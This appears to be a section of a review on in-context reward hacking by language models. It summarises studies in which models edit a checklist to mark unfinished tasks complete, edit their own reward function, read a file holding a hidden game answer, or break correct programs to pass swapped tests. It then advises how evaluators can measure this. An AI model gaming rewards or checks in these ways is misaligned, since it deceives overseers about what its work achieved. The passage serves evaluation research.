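Feedback can also cause unwanted behaviour in a model with no hidden objective. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. It usually develops in training, but in 2024 several groups, including one led by Pan, studied in-context reward hacking, which needs no change to the weights. The model repeatedly revises its work in response to feedback and moves towards whatever the feedback favours. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a loop in which the same language model writes a text and scores it. The paper counts a significant gap between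 the model's scores and human ratings as hacking.

In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts affect this behaviour. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist to mark unfinished research tasks as complete. After each failed attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward and asked it to reflect on how to do better.

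GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 per cent of the series with feedback. More chances alone cannot explain this. Zero edits in 10,000 attempts implies a rate below about 0.03 per cent, so ten independent attempts would produce an edit less than 0.3 per cent of the time. For three stronger models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent, though the figures for two of them come from only 32 series each.

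These tasks make hacking unusually likely because no honest attempt could earn a high reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues also gave the reward and the request to reflect together, so their experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. It still shows that a safety test with single attempts can miss behaviour that appears readily in a loop.

Training can then make such behaviour part of the weights. The same researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on its high-scoring attempts from these series. In two of three runs, the model then occasionally edited its own reward function when it had only one attempt. Models trained on single-attempt data never did this, but two of their three runs ended early, so the comparison is weak.

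Memory can also make a hack persist from one task to the next. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row with access to files, one of which contained the hidden word. Two of the models never opened that file. The other three often played several games before finding it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

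Without memory, a hack in one game should not make a hack in the next more likely. This pattern therefore suggests that the record of the first hack encouraged the others. Clearing the memory after the first hack would test this. In other single-player games, Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but did not eliminate them.

In these studies, the feedback accurately reported a score that was easy to exploit. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied incorrect feedback. They asked models to write and revise programs, but swapped the expected outputs of two tests. A correct program then failed those tests, and a model that trusted the result might break the program to pass them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and smaller open models made such changes.

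Training models to revise programs made the problem much worse. In Qwen3 8B, hacking errors rose from 229 to 855, perhaps partly because the trained model had more correct programs to spoil. When Chen and colleagues added examples with false feedback to the training data, the number fell to 85, although the model's first programs were about as good. Another language model counted the errors, and its judgments matched the researchers' on 47 of 50 examples.

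Some of these errors are closer to misplaced trust than to cheating. A programmer who believes a test is correct should change a program that fails it. A model learns to rely on feedback that is reliable throughout training, and to be more sceptical if the feedback is sometimes wrong. This scepticism made the more robust Qwen model slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests.

### What to measure

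An evaluator should record what a model does on every attempt, not just its first attempt or its best score. The record should include harmful actions and skipped checks as well as successes, because these can change in different directions. Detecting rare behaviour requires many repetitions. If a model hacks in 2 per cent of series of attempts, an evaluator needs about 150 series for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

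The series of attempts should be at least as long as those the model will face in use, and run in the same harness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that running a system for longer, or giving it more memories than it had in training, changes its conditions. A model that behaves well over three attempts may therefore not behave well over thirty.

Evaluators can test whether a model uses rewards by changing the rewards while keeping the attempts the same, as the experiments with flipped and random rewards did for programming. For safety, they should also include false feedback and feedback that rewards an obvious shortcut. A model that ignores all feedback would pass both safety tests, so evaluators also need a test with accurate, useful feedback.

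Varying a model's memory helps to locate the cause of a behaviour. An evaluator can clear the memory between attempts, keep only successes, or copy the record of a hack into a new run. If the copied record makes hacking much more common, clearing such records should help to control it. If the model hacks just as often with an empty memory, the tendency is in its weights, and clearing the memory will not remove it.
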